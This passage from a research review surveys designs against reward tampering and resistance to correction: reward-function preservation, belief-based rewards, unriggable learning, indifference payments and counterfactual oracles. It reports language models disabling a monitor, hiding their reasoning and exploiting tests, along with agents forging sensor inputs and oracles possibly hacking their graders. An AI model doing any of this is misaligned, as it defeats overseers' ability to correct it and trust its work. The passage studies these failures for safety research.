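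The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses an action and doesn't consider later rewards, so a later change to its goal cannot raise this one. In practice, someone has to estimate Q, which in a complex task means training a network to predict it. Blocking an update must also lower the agent's reward, because otherwise the reward does not discourage blocking.

In experiments on a version of this gridworld, Hudson's agent usually behaved as intended, while agents given ordinary training, bonuses for updates or a hard-coded rule to accept them almost never did. Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found them planning to cheat. When the models learned that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time. When the prompt instead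 described the transformed goal, they did so 1.0% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. The new goal reduced resistance to correction but did not fix the flaw in the task, and the models still exploited the tests in 92.2% of cases. Because the experiment used a prompt, it shows that the models could follow a description of such a goal, but it did not test whether training would instil one.

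### Three assumptions about the reward function

The results about preserving or ignoring the reward function rest on three assumptions, which appear as missing arrows in Everitt and colleagues' diagrams.

The reward function must be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails when others can inspect it. Suppose two companies' purchasing agents can read each other's reward functions before they negotiate. One agent could rewrite its function to look more cooperative and get a better deal, which its current function would score highly. Everitt and colleagues mention this kind of failure.

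The function must also be *uninformative* about how the world behaves. Suppose a warehouse owner adjusts the robot's reward whenever part of the floor becomes unsafe. The robot can then learn about the floor from the adjustments, and if it plans for changes to its goal, it may provoke a change to see how the owner reacts. An agent that ignores such changes doesn't need this assumption, because it plans as though it will never see a later version of the function.

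Finally, the function must be *state-based*, meaning that it may score the rocks and diamonds but not which reward function is in force. A well-meaning designer could easily break this rule by subtracting 100 points if the reward function ever changes, hoping to deter tampering. The agent would then lose 100 points if the user corrected a faulty function, so even an agent that ignores how the correction would affect its later behaviour would have a reason to avoid the user. Hudson's theorems exclude such goals as well.

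Privacy is especially hard to guarantee for a program on a physical computer, where people can see the program's output and other machines may use it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) point out in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* that work on reward tampering often assumes the reward function does not directly influence the rest of the world. Everitt and colleagues accept that their assumptions will not fully hold in many settings and recommend judging the consequences case by case.

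### Fake diamonds

Scoring the future with today's reward function doesn't help against input tampering. If the function counts diamonds in a camera image, it will count a forged diamond too.

Everitt and colleagues model this on a second board, where the agent and the reward function share a view of only four cells, above and to the right of the agent. The reward is the number of diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. One tile adds a fake diamond to one of the four cells, and another adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in the view wherever the agent goes, but adding a fifth fake removes them all. An ordinary learner does best by collecting four fake diamonds and then viewing the goal area, where it can earn up to 4 per step. The board's one real diamond is worth 1.

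An agent that shares a camera with its reward function has some reason to keep the lens clear, because covering it would also block the agent's view of the board. If the reward function had a separate camera, the agent could forge that camera's image and still see where it was going. A second camera would therefore strengthen the incentive to tamper, unless the agent could not reach it.

One solution is to let the reward depend on the whole history of observations and actions instead of the latest image. On this board, the reward function could reward the agent only if it steps up, steps right (which pushes the diamond into the goal area) and then stops. Everitt and colleagues generalise this to any task that some deterministic policy reliably completes. For each such task, there is a history-based reward function that avoids the input-tampering problem by rewarding the agent only for as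 long as the agent follows that policy.

This proves that a suitable function exists but does little to help designers find a useful one. A designer who already knew the right policy could program it directly. With five choices per step (four moves and standing still), a ten-step episode has 9,765,625 possible action sequences, and a function built this way accepts only one. A useful function would have to accept finished work however the agent completed it and reject every forgery, including those nobody had thought of. Even a perfect history-based function could not penalise an agent for replacing it, so designers would still need one of the remedies for reward-function tampering.

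### Rewarding beliefs instead of observations

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard suggested defining an agent's goal in terms of the world model it learns from its observations and actions. He explains the idea by introspection in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), saying that people can avoid deluding themselves because they evaluate situations through a mental model they infer from what they see.

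Everitt and colleagues turn this into belief-based rewards. The agent has a predictive model, which uses a belief state B_t to summarise the history so far and forecast later observations. The reward function takes the belief state as input, so the reward is R(B_t; Θ). If the robot tapes a picture of a diamond to its lens, the next image shows a diamond in the goal area, but the belief state can also record that the robot has just put up a picture. A good model predicts that this "diamond" will follow the lens around and that the real one is still by the wall. Given that belief state, the reward function returns zero reward.

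The agent could still try to change the predictive model. One model might encode 90% confidence that the diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), while another encodes the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first encoding would reward the opposite behaviour under the second, even though nothing in the warehouse had changed. Further training could change the encoding as easily as tampering could.

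If the reward function stays fixed, an agent that plans for changes to its predictive model may have an instrumental goal to preserve that model, and so might resist training that would improve it. An agent that ignores such changes has no instrumental goal to influence the model, provided the model is private. Everitt and colleagues combine this second agent with current-reward-function optimisation. Under their assumptions, the resulting agent has no instrumental goal to tamper in either way.

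Even then, belief-based rewards solve the problem only if the reward function correctly determines from the agent's belief state whether the task is done. If it wrongly rewards some belief states, the agent may seek those states instead of doing the task. Everitt and colleagues argue that an agent with no incentive to alter its predictive model will at least keep a stable relation between states and beliefs, so its beliefs can in principle be interpreted.

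The observations must also reveal progress on the task. A belief state contains no information beyond the history it summarises, and training a model to predict observations does not teach it to represent a difference that will never show up in them. The gridworld meets this condition because the agent can clear its lens, so keeping track of the real diamond improves its predictions. The warehouse might not meet it, since if a glass imitation and a diamond always look the same to the camera, distinguishing them does not improve the model's predictions. A designer can reduce the problem by giving reward only when the evidence is clear. This gives the agent a reason to produce evidence, but it works only if the task can leave observable evidence.

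*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) divides the state into an inner part and a "self-delusion" that distorts what the agent perceives. It proves a related result: an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the inner part. But the proof assumes a utility function that already refers to the inner part, and a designer would have to build one.

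Hibbard acknowledges in the journal version, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), that the specifications build in assumptions about the environment and won't work in every environment. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* addresses the need for an accurate model by arguing that agents without one will have simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. That error has immediate consequences, but a model that can't distinguish glass from diamond could predict every image perfectly and still give the wrong reward.

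### Tests on trained agents

Everitt and colleagues set aside whether training would produce an agent with the objective they analyse, which is a serious gap for current-reward-function optimisation. If nobody can alter the reward function during training, Θ_t equals Θ_k at every step and the ordinary and redesigned totals are identical, so training can't favour an agent with the safer objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes how the difference might appear later. An AI that never had a chance to tamper could come to see its past rewards as the output of a particular mechanism, and act on this once it can reach the mechanism.

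*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies a version of the idea to trained agents. The agent first learns a reward model from experience that contains no tampering. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the agent trains two temporary copies of itself, one with that experience and one without, and scores the behaviour of both using its current estimates. It keeps the experience only if learning from it doesn't lower the score. The copies need substantial training before the comparison, because when the researchers ran the check after every update, the agent already rated the new behaviour more highly by the time its actions changed.

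The researchers tested this in four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks. In their version of rocks and diamonds, a switch raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. Ordinary learners exploited such flaws, while the new method performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. In the tomato gridworld, it succeeded only when the researchers supplied a model of the world that tracked the real tomatoes. Belief-based rewards also require such a model.

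A much simpler method, which freezes the reward model after the clean experience and then trains the agent on it, did as well as training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from the clean experience. Without any clean experience, the full method did no better than ordinary learning in a small test world. The researchers also prove that if the method's estimates of true return are off by at most ε, it rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε, though smaller losses can get through.

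*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) shows how readily trained agents use such a shortcut when nothing discourages it. The agents received extra reward for satisfying simulated needs, such as seeing a new view or picking up an object. Metoyer then added a free action that reset every need to zero just before the program computed the reward. On a task that involves unlocking a door, average success over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136. In Metoyer's earlier study, agents learned to press a similar button and stopped solving the task, even though solving it was optimal under their reward. Removing tampering from the optimal policy would not have helped those agents, because the optimal policy already did not include it.

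Designers can also protect a safety rule from the agent's training. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, trains a network in a small simulated world where people ask for water. One component learns from what happens to the person, rather than from a report, which actions are acceptable, and it vetoes harmful ones. The network's own reward can't train this component. Networks with this protection caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. The guarantee requires protected updates and a correct model of what each action leads to, and Balogh has no general result on whether the network would choose to keep the mechanism.

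### Side effects and the wrong reward

An agent may damage something it has no incentive to change, as with the vase. Farquhar and colleagues treat current-reward-function optimisation as one case of a general method, in which an agent scores its plans as if they will not affect some sensitive part of the world. They show that this makes the agent safe only if the sensitive part is "stable", meaning side effects are unlikely to harm it. They tested the method on a simulated recommender system whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. Removing the incentive to shift users' preferences slowed the drift in those preferences but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. They suggest that an isolated reward program might reasonably count as stable, but consider stability hard to prove.

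Everitt and colleagues also leave open how to specify a good reward. Protecting an agent's reward function from tampering does not correct what the function rewards. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the course. If their reward model had learned that boosts were valuable, their method would have let the boat continue, because its estimates would have shown no problem.

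## Can the reward depend on something the agent cannot influence?

Designers who find they have rewarded the wrong thing need the agent to accept a better goal, and one way to provide it is to let people tell the agent what they want while it works. Their answers help determine its reward, so an agent that can choose whom to ask, or affect what they say, can pick a goal that is easier to achieve. Several proposals try to prevent this by tying the reward to a fact or event that the agent cannot affect.

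### Choosing whom to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function while pursuing it. The paper describes the learning process ρ by P(R | h, ρ), the probability that R is the right reward function after a complete history h of actions and observations. The agent tries to maximize its score under whichever function it ends up with.

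In one example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. Banking is easy and scores 10, while medicine is hard and scores 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", so the child asks the mother. Even if asking her costs 1 point, the child still does so, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. The child therefore loses a point under either reward function in order to choose which one applies. Asking the father would have scored 10 instead of 9 if banking is the right career, and 1 instead of 0 if medicine is.

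Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if the agent's policy π makes no difference to the expected reward function,

Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R,

where ξ is the agent's prior over possible environments. The same must hold from any point partway through a history. The child's process is riggable, because this sum equals the banker function R_B under one policy and the doctor function R_D under the other. If the child instead thinks that all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the sum is ½R_B + ½R_D whichever parent the child asks, and the process is unriggable.

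An *uninfluenceable* process meets a stricter condition. There must be a rule η that assigns probabilities to reward functions from the environment μ alone, so that the agent's history matters only as evidence about μ:

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ).

If a child knows that the parents agree on a career, but not which one they favour, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same existing fact. The process with four equally likely combinations of the parents' preferences is influenceable. When the parents disagree, the result depends on which parent the child asks, and no fixed rule can make both careers certain in the same environment.

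Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds in a weaker sense. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward functions, and therefore the same optimal behaviour, provided the set of environments is large enough.

This equivalence also shows that neither property ensures the reward function is the right one. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its reward function normally favours its own side. Before the toss, the agent can reverse this so that it earns reward when its opponent wins. The chance that the reward favours white is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the switch because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning. By the equivalence theorem, throwing the game is also the optimal policy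 for some uninfluenceable process.

### Treating people's answers as evidence

One way to build an uninfluenceable process is to make the reward depend on what the user really wants, which Everitt and colleagues write as Θ\*. The agent never observes Θ\*, so it treats corrections, demonstrations and other data from the user as evidence about Θ\* and maximises expected reward given its current beliefs. They call this *direct learning*.

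Such an agent can't tamper with its reward function, because the definition puts Θ\* beyond its control, but it can still affect the data. Everitt and colleagues show that if the data are private, uninformative about how the world behaves and not part of the reward itself, the only instrumental goal the agent can have for them is to make them more informative about Θ\*. On the rocks-and-diamonds board, the agent visits a trustworthy user as soon as possible and does not update on a source it knows to be unreliable.

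To learn from a message D, the agent needs a likelihood, the probability of receiving D given each possible Θ\* and the circumstances. The agent never sees Θ\*, so it can't check how often messages match what users want and can't learn the likelihood from experience. The designer must write it by hand. One suggestion is to assume that users are "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that they usually choose actions that serve their goals but sometimes make mistakes. That might describe a person typing a correction, but not a message that the agent has overwritten.

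The consequences show up on the same board, with its one diamond and two rocks, if each wanted stone in the goal area scores 1 per step and each unwanted one scores −1. The agent starts at even odds, and the designer's likelihood treats messages as 90% accurate:

- After the message "rocks", pushing in both rocks has an expected score of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6.
- After the message "diamonds", pushing in the diamond has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

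Asking the user is therefore worth 1.2 on average. If the agent knows how to overwrite the message with "rocks" but would still treat the forged message as 90% accurate, it values overwriting at 1.6, even though the forged message carries no information and pushing in both rocks is worth 0 on average.

This agent has inconsistent beliefs, because it is certain what the message will be but plans to treat it as new information. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* uses this kind of inconsistency to rule out tampering. Its agent treats the reward signal as evidence about an unknown utility function u. Distribution B predicts the reward the agent will observe in a state, and distribution C gives the reward implied by the agent's beliefs about u. The agent may take only actions for which B and C agree in every state that might result. In the example with the messages, this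 rule forbids overwriting because B gives "rocks" a probability of 1 and C gives it a probability of one half.

With this restriction, the paper proves that an action's value reduces to Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s), which depends on the states the action leads to, not on the reward signal. Designers don't have to list the possible ways of tampering, but they do need a prior over utility functions that agrees with B whenever nothing has distorted the signal. How to specify such a prior robustly is an open question. The restriction also permits some tampering. If the agent replaced the user with a coin toss, "rocks" would still have a probability of one half, so B and C would agree and the action would be allowed.

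### What people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate another approach with an envelope. If the designers tell an agent to maximise the reward function that someone put in the envelope an hour ago, the agent can't change that function. If they specify the function that will be in the envelope in an hour, the agent can write its own. But they could also specify the function that someone *would have* put there in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but this doesn't change what would have been there if the agent had stayed off.

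To generalise this, the designer chooses a default policy, and the agent maximises the reward function that the learning process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy. Everitt and colleagues call this a *counterfactual reward function*, and using it makes any learning process uninfluenceable. If the actual reward function is private, uninformative and state-based, the agent's only instrumental goal for it is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. On their board, the default policy walks to the user and stays there. An agent that has learned how the user responds can predict the correction and gather diamonds without visiting the user.

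Armstrong and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld version of the career example, where each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Under their default policy, the agent walks to the mother, so they treated her answer as correct.

| What the agent expects | Ordinary learner, by its own estimate | Ordinary learner, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
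| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows. In the second, it avoids both parents because staying uncertain lets it count half the value of the banker's money. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer. The counterfactual learner does better in all three cases, but the standard of success favours it because the researchers used its default policy to decide which parent was right.

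If the same causal mechanisms operate in the real and imagined worlds, a counterfactual agent can learn how people respond and doesn't need a handwritten likelihood. But it may ignore a real correction that people would not have made under the default policy. For example, a warehouse owner might see the robot cracking diamonds and tell it to be gentler. If the default policy has the robot stand beside the owner, it cracks nothing in the imagined world and the owner never complains, so the real complaint doesn't count. A direct learner can also ignore a valid correction if its likelihood wrongly treats the message as uninformative. Everitt and colleagues add that an incentive to seek information can itself be dangerous, for example if the agent forcibly interrogates the user.

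Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". The designers would therefore have to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". If the agent plays itself a recording of the mother's voice, the theorem can't be used to determine whether it has asked her.

### Paying an agent to be indifferent

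Sometimes people want the agent to respond to an event that it can affect, such as someone pressing an off switch. *Indifference methods* adjust the reward so that the agent has no reason to cause or prevent the event. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) represents an event X by an indicator variable I_X, which assigns each complete history the probability that X happened in it. The event is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the expected value of I_X is the same under every policy.

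In one thought experiment, a robot hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks. Half the people who arrive are adults, and a person's appearance correctly indicates whether they are an adult two thirds of the time. The robot loses 1 point each time it checks someone's ID. Humans check its decisions 1% of the time, and it loses 1 point if they find a mistake. At the bar, it earns 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. The robot gives everybody a wristband because that is worth 0.99 points per person, compared with about 0.50 for giving them only to people who look old enough.

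One remedy is to change the reward's condition from "has a wristband" to "would have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID". In this model, the new condition depends only on the person's age, which the robot cannot change. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. But the actual wristband no longer affects whom the robot serves, so if a guard removed one from a drunk adult, the robot would get the same reward for serving that person as before.

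Where people want to keep control, the designers can compensate the agent for the change. When its goal changes from R to R′, it receives a one-off reward of

C = V\*(R) − V(R′),

where V\*(R) is the most it could have expected from then on under R, and V(R′) is what it expects under R′. It then expects V(R′) + C = V\*(R), exactly as if its goal had never changed. If continuing to work is worth 10 to a robot and shutting down is worth 2, it receives 8 when it shuts down, and so gains nothing by blocking the shutdown or by causing it. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that when the change comes at a set time, an agent with this reward acts optimally for R before the change and for R′ after it.

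The values must come from the agent's own model of the world, even if that model is wrong. If the designers calculate a compensating reward of 8 but the robot thinks its work is worth 12, it expects to gain 2 by blocking the shutdown. The compensating reward is also unstable, because the agent would lose nothing by deleting it. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest multiplying V(R′) in the formula by a number slightly less than 1, so that the agent benefits a little from keeping the reward. Even then, an indifferent agent has no reason to repair a broken switch.

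Hudson points out that an earlier method for making agents safely interruptible works only if the state description leaves out the agent and the shutdown signals. Hudson's own design allows the description to include them, but it needs a function that equals 1 when an update arrived through a designated channel. That function also equals 1 when an impostor gains access to the channel and sends an update, unless the designers find a way to define how an impostor differs from an engineer.

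Armstrong and O'Rourke also show how to make an agent behave as though an unriggable event Z could never happen. The designers pay it a constant c whenever Z happens and the usual reward R otherwise. Its expected reward is then

c · P(Z) + P(not Z) · E(R | not Z).

Because the agent can't affect P(Z), its actions change its expected reward only through the cases where Z doesn't happen, so it plans only for those cases.

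### Answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies this idea to an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. An oracle can still influence the world through its answers. If it predicts that a company will fail, investors may panic and make the prediction come true. The paper assumes the worst case, in which at least one possible answer would persuade people to release the oracle and release would earn it the maximum reward.

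Their *counterfactual oracle* answers a question about some measurable quantity F, such as a share price in three months' time:

1. The oracle gives an answer o.
2. With a small probability, an "erasure" event E occurs. Nobody ever reads the answer, and an automated system waits for the true value of F, then gives the oracle a score S(F, o).
3. Otherwise, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of 0 before anyone reads the answer.

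The oracle's reward is I_E · S(F, o), where F is the quantity it predicts, o is its answer, and I_E is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it (event E) and 0 otherwise. For S, Armstrong and O'Rourke use a proper scoring rule, such as S(F, o) = −(F − o)², which gives the highest expected score for reporting the true expected value. The oracle does best by answering E(F | E), the average value of F in cases where nobody reads the answer. Its answer can't affect F in those cases, so it has no incentive to make a prediction come true. An answer that persuades people to release the oracle earns nothing extra, because the reward is 0 whenever people read the answer. The chance of erasure scales the expected score of every answer equally, so the best answer stays the same even if erasures are rare.

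*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the oracle design with two copies of the world. The reward depends only on the copy in which nobody reads the oracle's answer, so the paper concludes that the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant that erases answers only in the model the oracle uses for planning. Real answers then don't have to be discarded, but the model must correctly predict what would happen if nobody read them.

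Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the counterfactual oracle in machine learning terms. Erasure corresponds to selecting a question for training, and the correct answer must come from a process the oracle can't affect. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, the selection happens after the system has answered. If the system can't predict the selection, it can't limit its good behavior to the questions used for training.

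Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of its original value plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would otherwise have earned 6 and the network predicted 6, it therefore earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero in erasure cases, where nobody read the prediction, but not in cases where people read it. The design should work this way, but it still gave readers the wrong number. The only prediction for this company that would have come true after people read it was 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

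### What counts as erased?

The proof doesn't need a theory of how a very capable system might manipulate people. It needs one event in which the answer affects neither F nor the grading, and it leaves the designers to define that event and build the equipment that produces it. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, states the main condition for a system that predicts its next observation. In the notation used here, it is

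P(F | E, o) = P(F | E, o′) for all answers o and o′.

If a technician reads a stored copy of the answer, or the grading system's activity reveals it, this equation can fail even though the log records an erasure. The oracle must also be unable to influence whether an erasure occurs. Under the scoring rule −(F − o)², an oracle that is not perfectly accurate loses points when there is an erasure and gets 0 otherwise, so it would prevent erasures if it could interfere with the random selection.

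The grading system is another weak point. Armstrong and O'Rourke's guarantee holds only if the oracle cannot manipulate the grader. In the comments on Wei Dai's post, Alex Turner objects that the grader is a physical system and that making it hard to hack raises the same problems as confining the AI. Wei Dai suggests storing the answer in memory with minimal processing and comparing it with an independently produced label, which at least seems less risky. Paul Christiano replies that gradient descent would not train the oracle to hack the grader, and that the danger depends on what goal the trained system ends up with.

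Wei Dai at first accepts this, but then notices that even an oracle that wants its answer to match the label could make them match by changing the label. The designers would need an oracle that ignores any influence it has over the label, which Wei Dai calls "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

The guarantee also depends on someone measuring F in every erasure case. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, people must try the treatment without having read the answer. Otherwise, the grader has nothing to compare the answer with.

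Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer is erased, because the first may predict that people will read the second one's answer. Suppose their profit formula applies to two oracles with separate erasure events, and people nearly always read one oracle's answer when the other's is erased. If the second predicts 6, the first should predict 7.8. The second should then predict 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88, and so on. The predictions are consistent with each other only when both are 10.5, so the self-fulfilling forecast returns even though neither oracle's score depends on anyone reading its own answer.

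A shared erasure event would fix this example, but only if the designers included every relevant oracle. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) finds no clean way to make a model ignore all such loops, because other systems may be predicting its output. It suggests having the model predict a world without powerful AI. But that world may differ from the real one in other ways, and even a world in which people ignore powerful predictive models would be unusual enough to raise the model's estimate of the chance that something strange was happening.

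A hostile agent could also exploit the erasure cases. Wei Dai considers the possibility that an unfriendly government or a misaligned AI will take control of the oracle's reward signal. Suppose the oracle expects a future AI to seize the grader and give full marks to any stored answer containing instructions that would have helped to build that AI. The oracle doesn't know whether its answer will be erased when it writes it, so it includes the instructions. If the answer isn't erased, people read them. This works only if the AI is willing to reward the oracle for help that people would have received only if the answer had not been erased.

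Short-range predictions make this attack harder, because the AI has to take over before the grader gives its score. The operators could also destroy the oracle without rewarding it if a takeover seemed imminent. But these measures protect the grader from other agents as well as from the oracle, and the original proof did not consider other agents.

### Forecasts that change what they describe

Even if erasure worked perfectly, people might not want the answer it produces. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, discusses recent proposals for prediction-only AI systems, some of which would ask how likely an event is if nobody learns the answer. Heitzig objects that the person asking does learn the answer, so the prediction doesn't describe their actual situation whenever their reaction affects the event.

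How serious this is depends on the question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* observes that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can prevent from coming true. An engineer who asks whether a bridge will collapse if nobody intervenes needs the forecast that a counterfactual oracle gives. But an investor who asks for next year's profit gets the wrong answer if the oracle predicts 6 and publishing that prediction leads to a profit of 7.8. Armstrong suggests comparing the oracle's predictions with and without the assumption that its answer is erased, which would show how much the answer might influence the outcome.

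Heitzig accepts that answers influence people and tries to remove the oracle's choice between them instead. Several predictions may each come true if announced, and an oracle free to pick one could steer events. Heitzig's oracle reports a set of values. For each set C that it might report, let f(C) be the outcome it expects. It must report the smallest set for which

{f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C} = C.

This set contains exactly the outcomes that could follow if readers acted on the report or any narrower part of it. Heitzig proves that a smallest such set always exists. For the company above, the report runs from 6 to 10.5 if it must be an interval and readers respond to it as they would to some figure within it.

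The oracle then has nothing to choose, but its answer depends on how it expects people to respond to every possible report. Heitzig also notes that such forecasts are difficult to elicit with proper scoring rules. The designers would therefore need another way to ensure that the oracle follows the rule, whereas in the erasure design the score alone is enough to elicit an honest answer.

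## Can a reward refer to the world instead of to sensor readings?

A counterfactual oracle is scored on a quantity that someone eventually measures, such as a share price. Many things people want from an AI system never produce such a measurement. Designers could instead attach the reward to a variable in the agent's world model, as belief-based rewards do, so that the reward depends on whether the agent believes the diamond is in the goal area and not on a camera image. This helps only if some variable in the model represents the diamond itself and the designers can identify it.

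### When does a variable stand for a thing?

*Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* (Armstrong, 2018) proposes a test for whether a symbol inside a machine refers to something outside it, a question philosophers have long debated. A variable X inside an agent is a symbol for a quantity x in a set of environments E if knowing X allows someone to predict x well in those environments. One measure of this is the mutual information between X and x, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Another is the conditional entropy H(x | X), the uncertainty about x that remains for someone who knows X.

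The result depends heavily on E. Suppose a programmer trains a neural network on pictures of black cats and white dogs. In those pictures, the network's output matches "cat" and "black" equally well, so only a white cat or a black dog could show which one it tracks.

Armstrong's main example compares a thermostat, a person who is determined to report the right temperature and may use instruments, and an idealised superintelligent robot with the same aim. Each has an internal variable that tracks temperature in a laboratory. In harder environments they come apart:

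| Environments | Thermostat | Person | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | tracks temperature | tracks temperature | tracks temperature |
| Ordinary life | fails if the sun heats its thermometer | tracks temperature | tracks temperature |
| A rather dumb adversary | fails | mostly tracks temperature | tracks temperature |
| A very intelligent adversary | fails | fails | tracks temperature |
| Every possible environment | fails | fails | fails in some |

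A person can track temperature better than the thermostat because they can see that the thermometer is in the sun and move it into the shade. Even in the sun, the thermostat's variable still follows the current in its wire, so Armstrong considers it more accurate to say that the thermostat measures current. In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* (2020), Armstrong asks what an agent's symbols are grounded as, and in which contexts, instead of whether they are well grounded. An engineer who finds a variable that tracks diamonds therefore also has to specify where and under what conditions it does so.

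The test also needs a definition of x that doesn't depend on X. If an engineer defines x as "a diamond in the goal area, or a picture of one on the lens", the camera passes the test because the definition counts its mistakes as correct.

### What optimisation does to a correlation

Suppose the warehouse owner logs 10,000 moments before the robot starts work, and the diamond is in the goal area in half of them. The robot's model, which has learned only from camera images, contains a variable X that equals 1 when the model represents the diamond as being there. X agrees with a human inspector in all but ten cases, five false positives and five false negatives, so it carries about 0.989 bits of information about x out of a possible 1. In the false positives, a picture of a diamond happened to be hanging in front of the lens.

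The robot then starts work and earns reward whenever X is 1. It hangs up the picture because that takes two steps, while pushing in the diamond takes ten, so a mistake that occurred once in 2,000 moments now occurs all the time.

The log shows how often the diamond is present when X equals 1 for ordinary reasons. This provides almost no evidence about how often the diamond is present when an agent has looked for the easiest way to make X equal 1, which is what the owner needs to know.

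A new log can be misleading too. While the picture is up, X is always 1 and the diamond is always by the wall. Because x never varies, H(x | X) is zero, which looks like a perfect result. But it would be zero if the robot had kept the diamond in place. Mutual information is also zero in both cases, so someone has to look at the floor to tell them apart.

For a reward, E has to include every situation the agent can bring about. This set grows as the agent becomes more capable, so a variable that was good enough for one agent may not be good enough for its successor.

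### When the world model changes

If an agent replaces its ontology, the set of states and objects in its model of the world, the new ontology may lack the variable that its reward refers to. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a particular temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer basic objects and may not appear in the model at all. Its utility function (the rule that scores states) then has nothing to score.

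AIXI avoids this problem because its reward depends only on its inputs, and the set of possible inputs stays the same whichever model it uses. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because the reward signal is then only a proxy for what the agent does to the world.

De Blanc proposes translating the old utility function. Let O₀ be the old model, O₁ the new one, and U the utility function on the states of O₀. A map φ assigns each state of O₁ a probability distribution over the states of O₀, and the agent scores a new state by the expected value of U under that distribution. A program searches for φ together with a second map in the opposite direction, and keeps the pair with which each model best predicts the other's transitions and sensor readings.

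In a test case, the agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten runs matches the new right-hand end to the old one, so the agent still goes to the right-hand end. It splits the new middle cell about equally between the two old interior cells.

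The right-hand end is an easy goal to translate because the agent can see when it has reached the end. If the goal had been the cell just before the end, the same map would give the five new cells utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. The agent would value the middle cell about half as much as the goal, although nobody chose to give it any value.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states, assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and isn't practical for large models. It also uses only the structure of the models, which can't determine what a goal was for. Suppose the warehouse robot's new model distinguishes mined diamonds from laboratory-grown ones, and the two look and move alike. A map based on structure would treat both as the old "diamond", and whether this is right depends on what the owner sells.

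### The pointers problem

Even if the robot asks the owner, the owner's wishes also refer to a model. Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that human values depend on latent variables, which a model infers rather than observes directly. People receive light and sound, but they care about trees, cars and other people's happiness. They care about the actual state of these things, not only their own estimates of it. For example, someone may hope that a person missing for ten years is living happily, even if they will never find out.

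Some latent variables may not correspond to anything. Wentworth gives the example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy, and doesn't just want to believe that they are. More generally, an AI that adopts a person's model may make bad predictions because the model is wrong, but a better model may not contain the variables that the person cares about.

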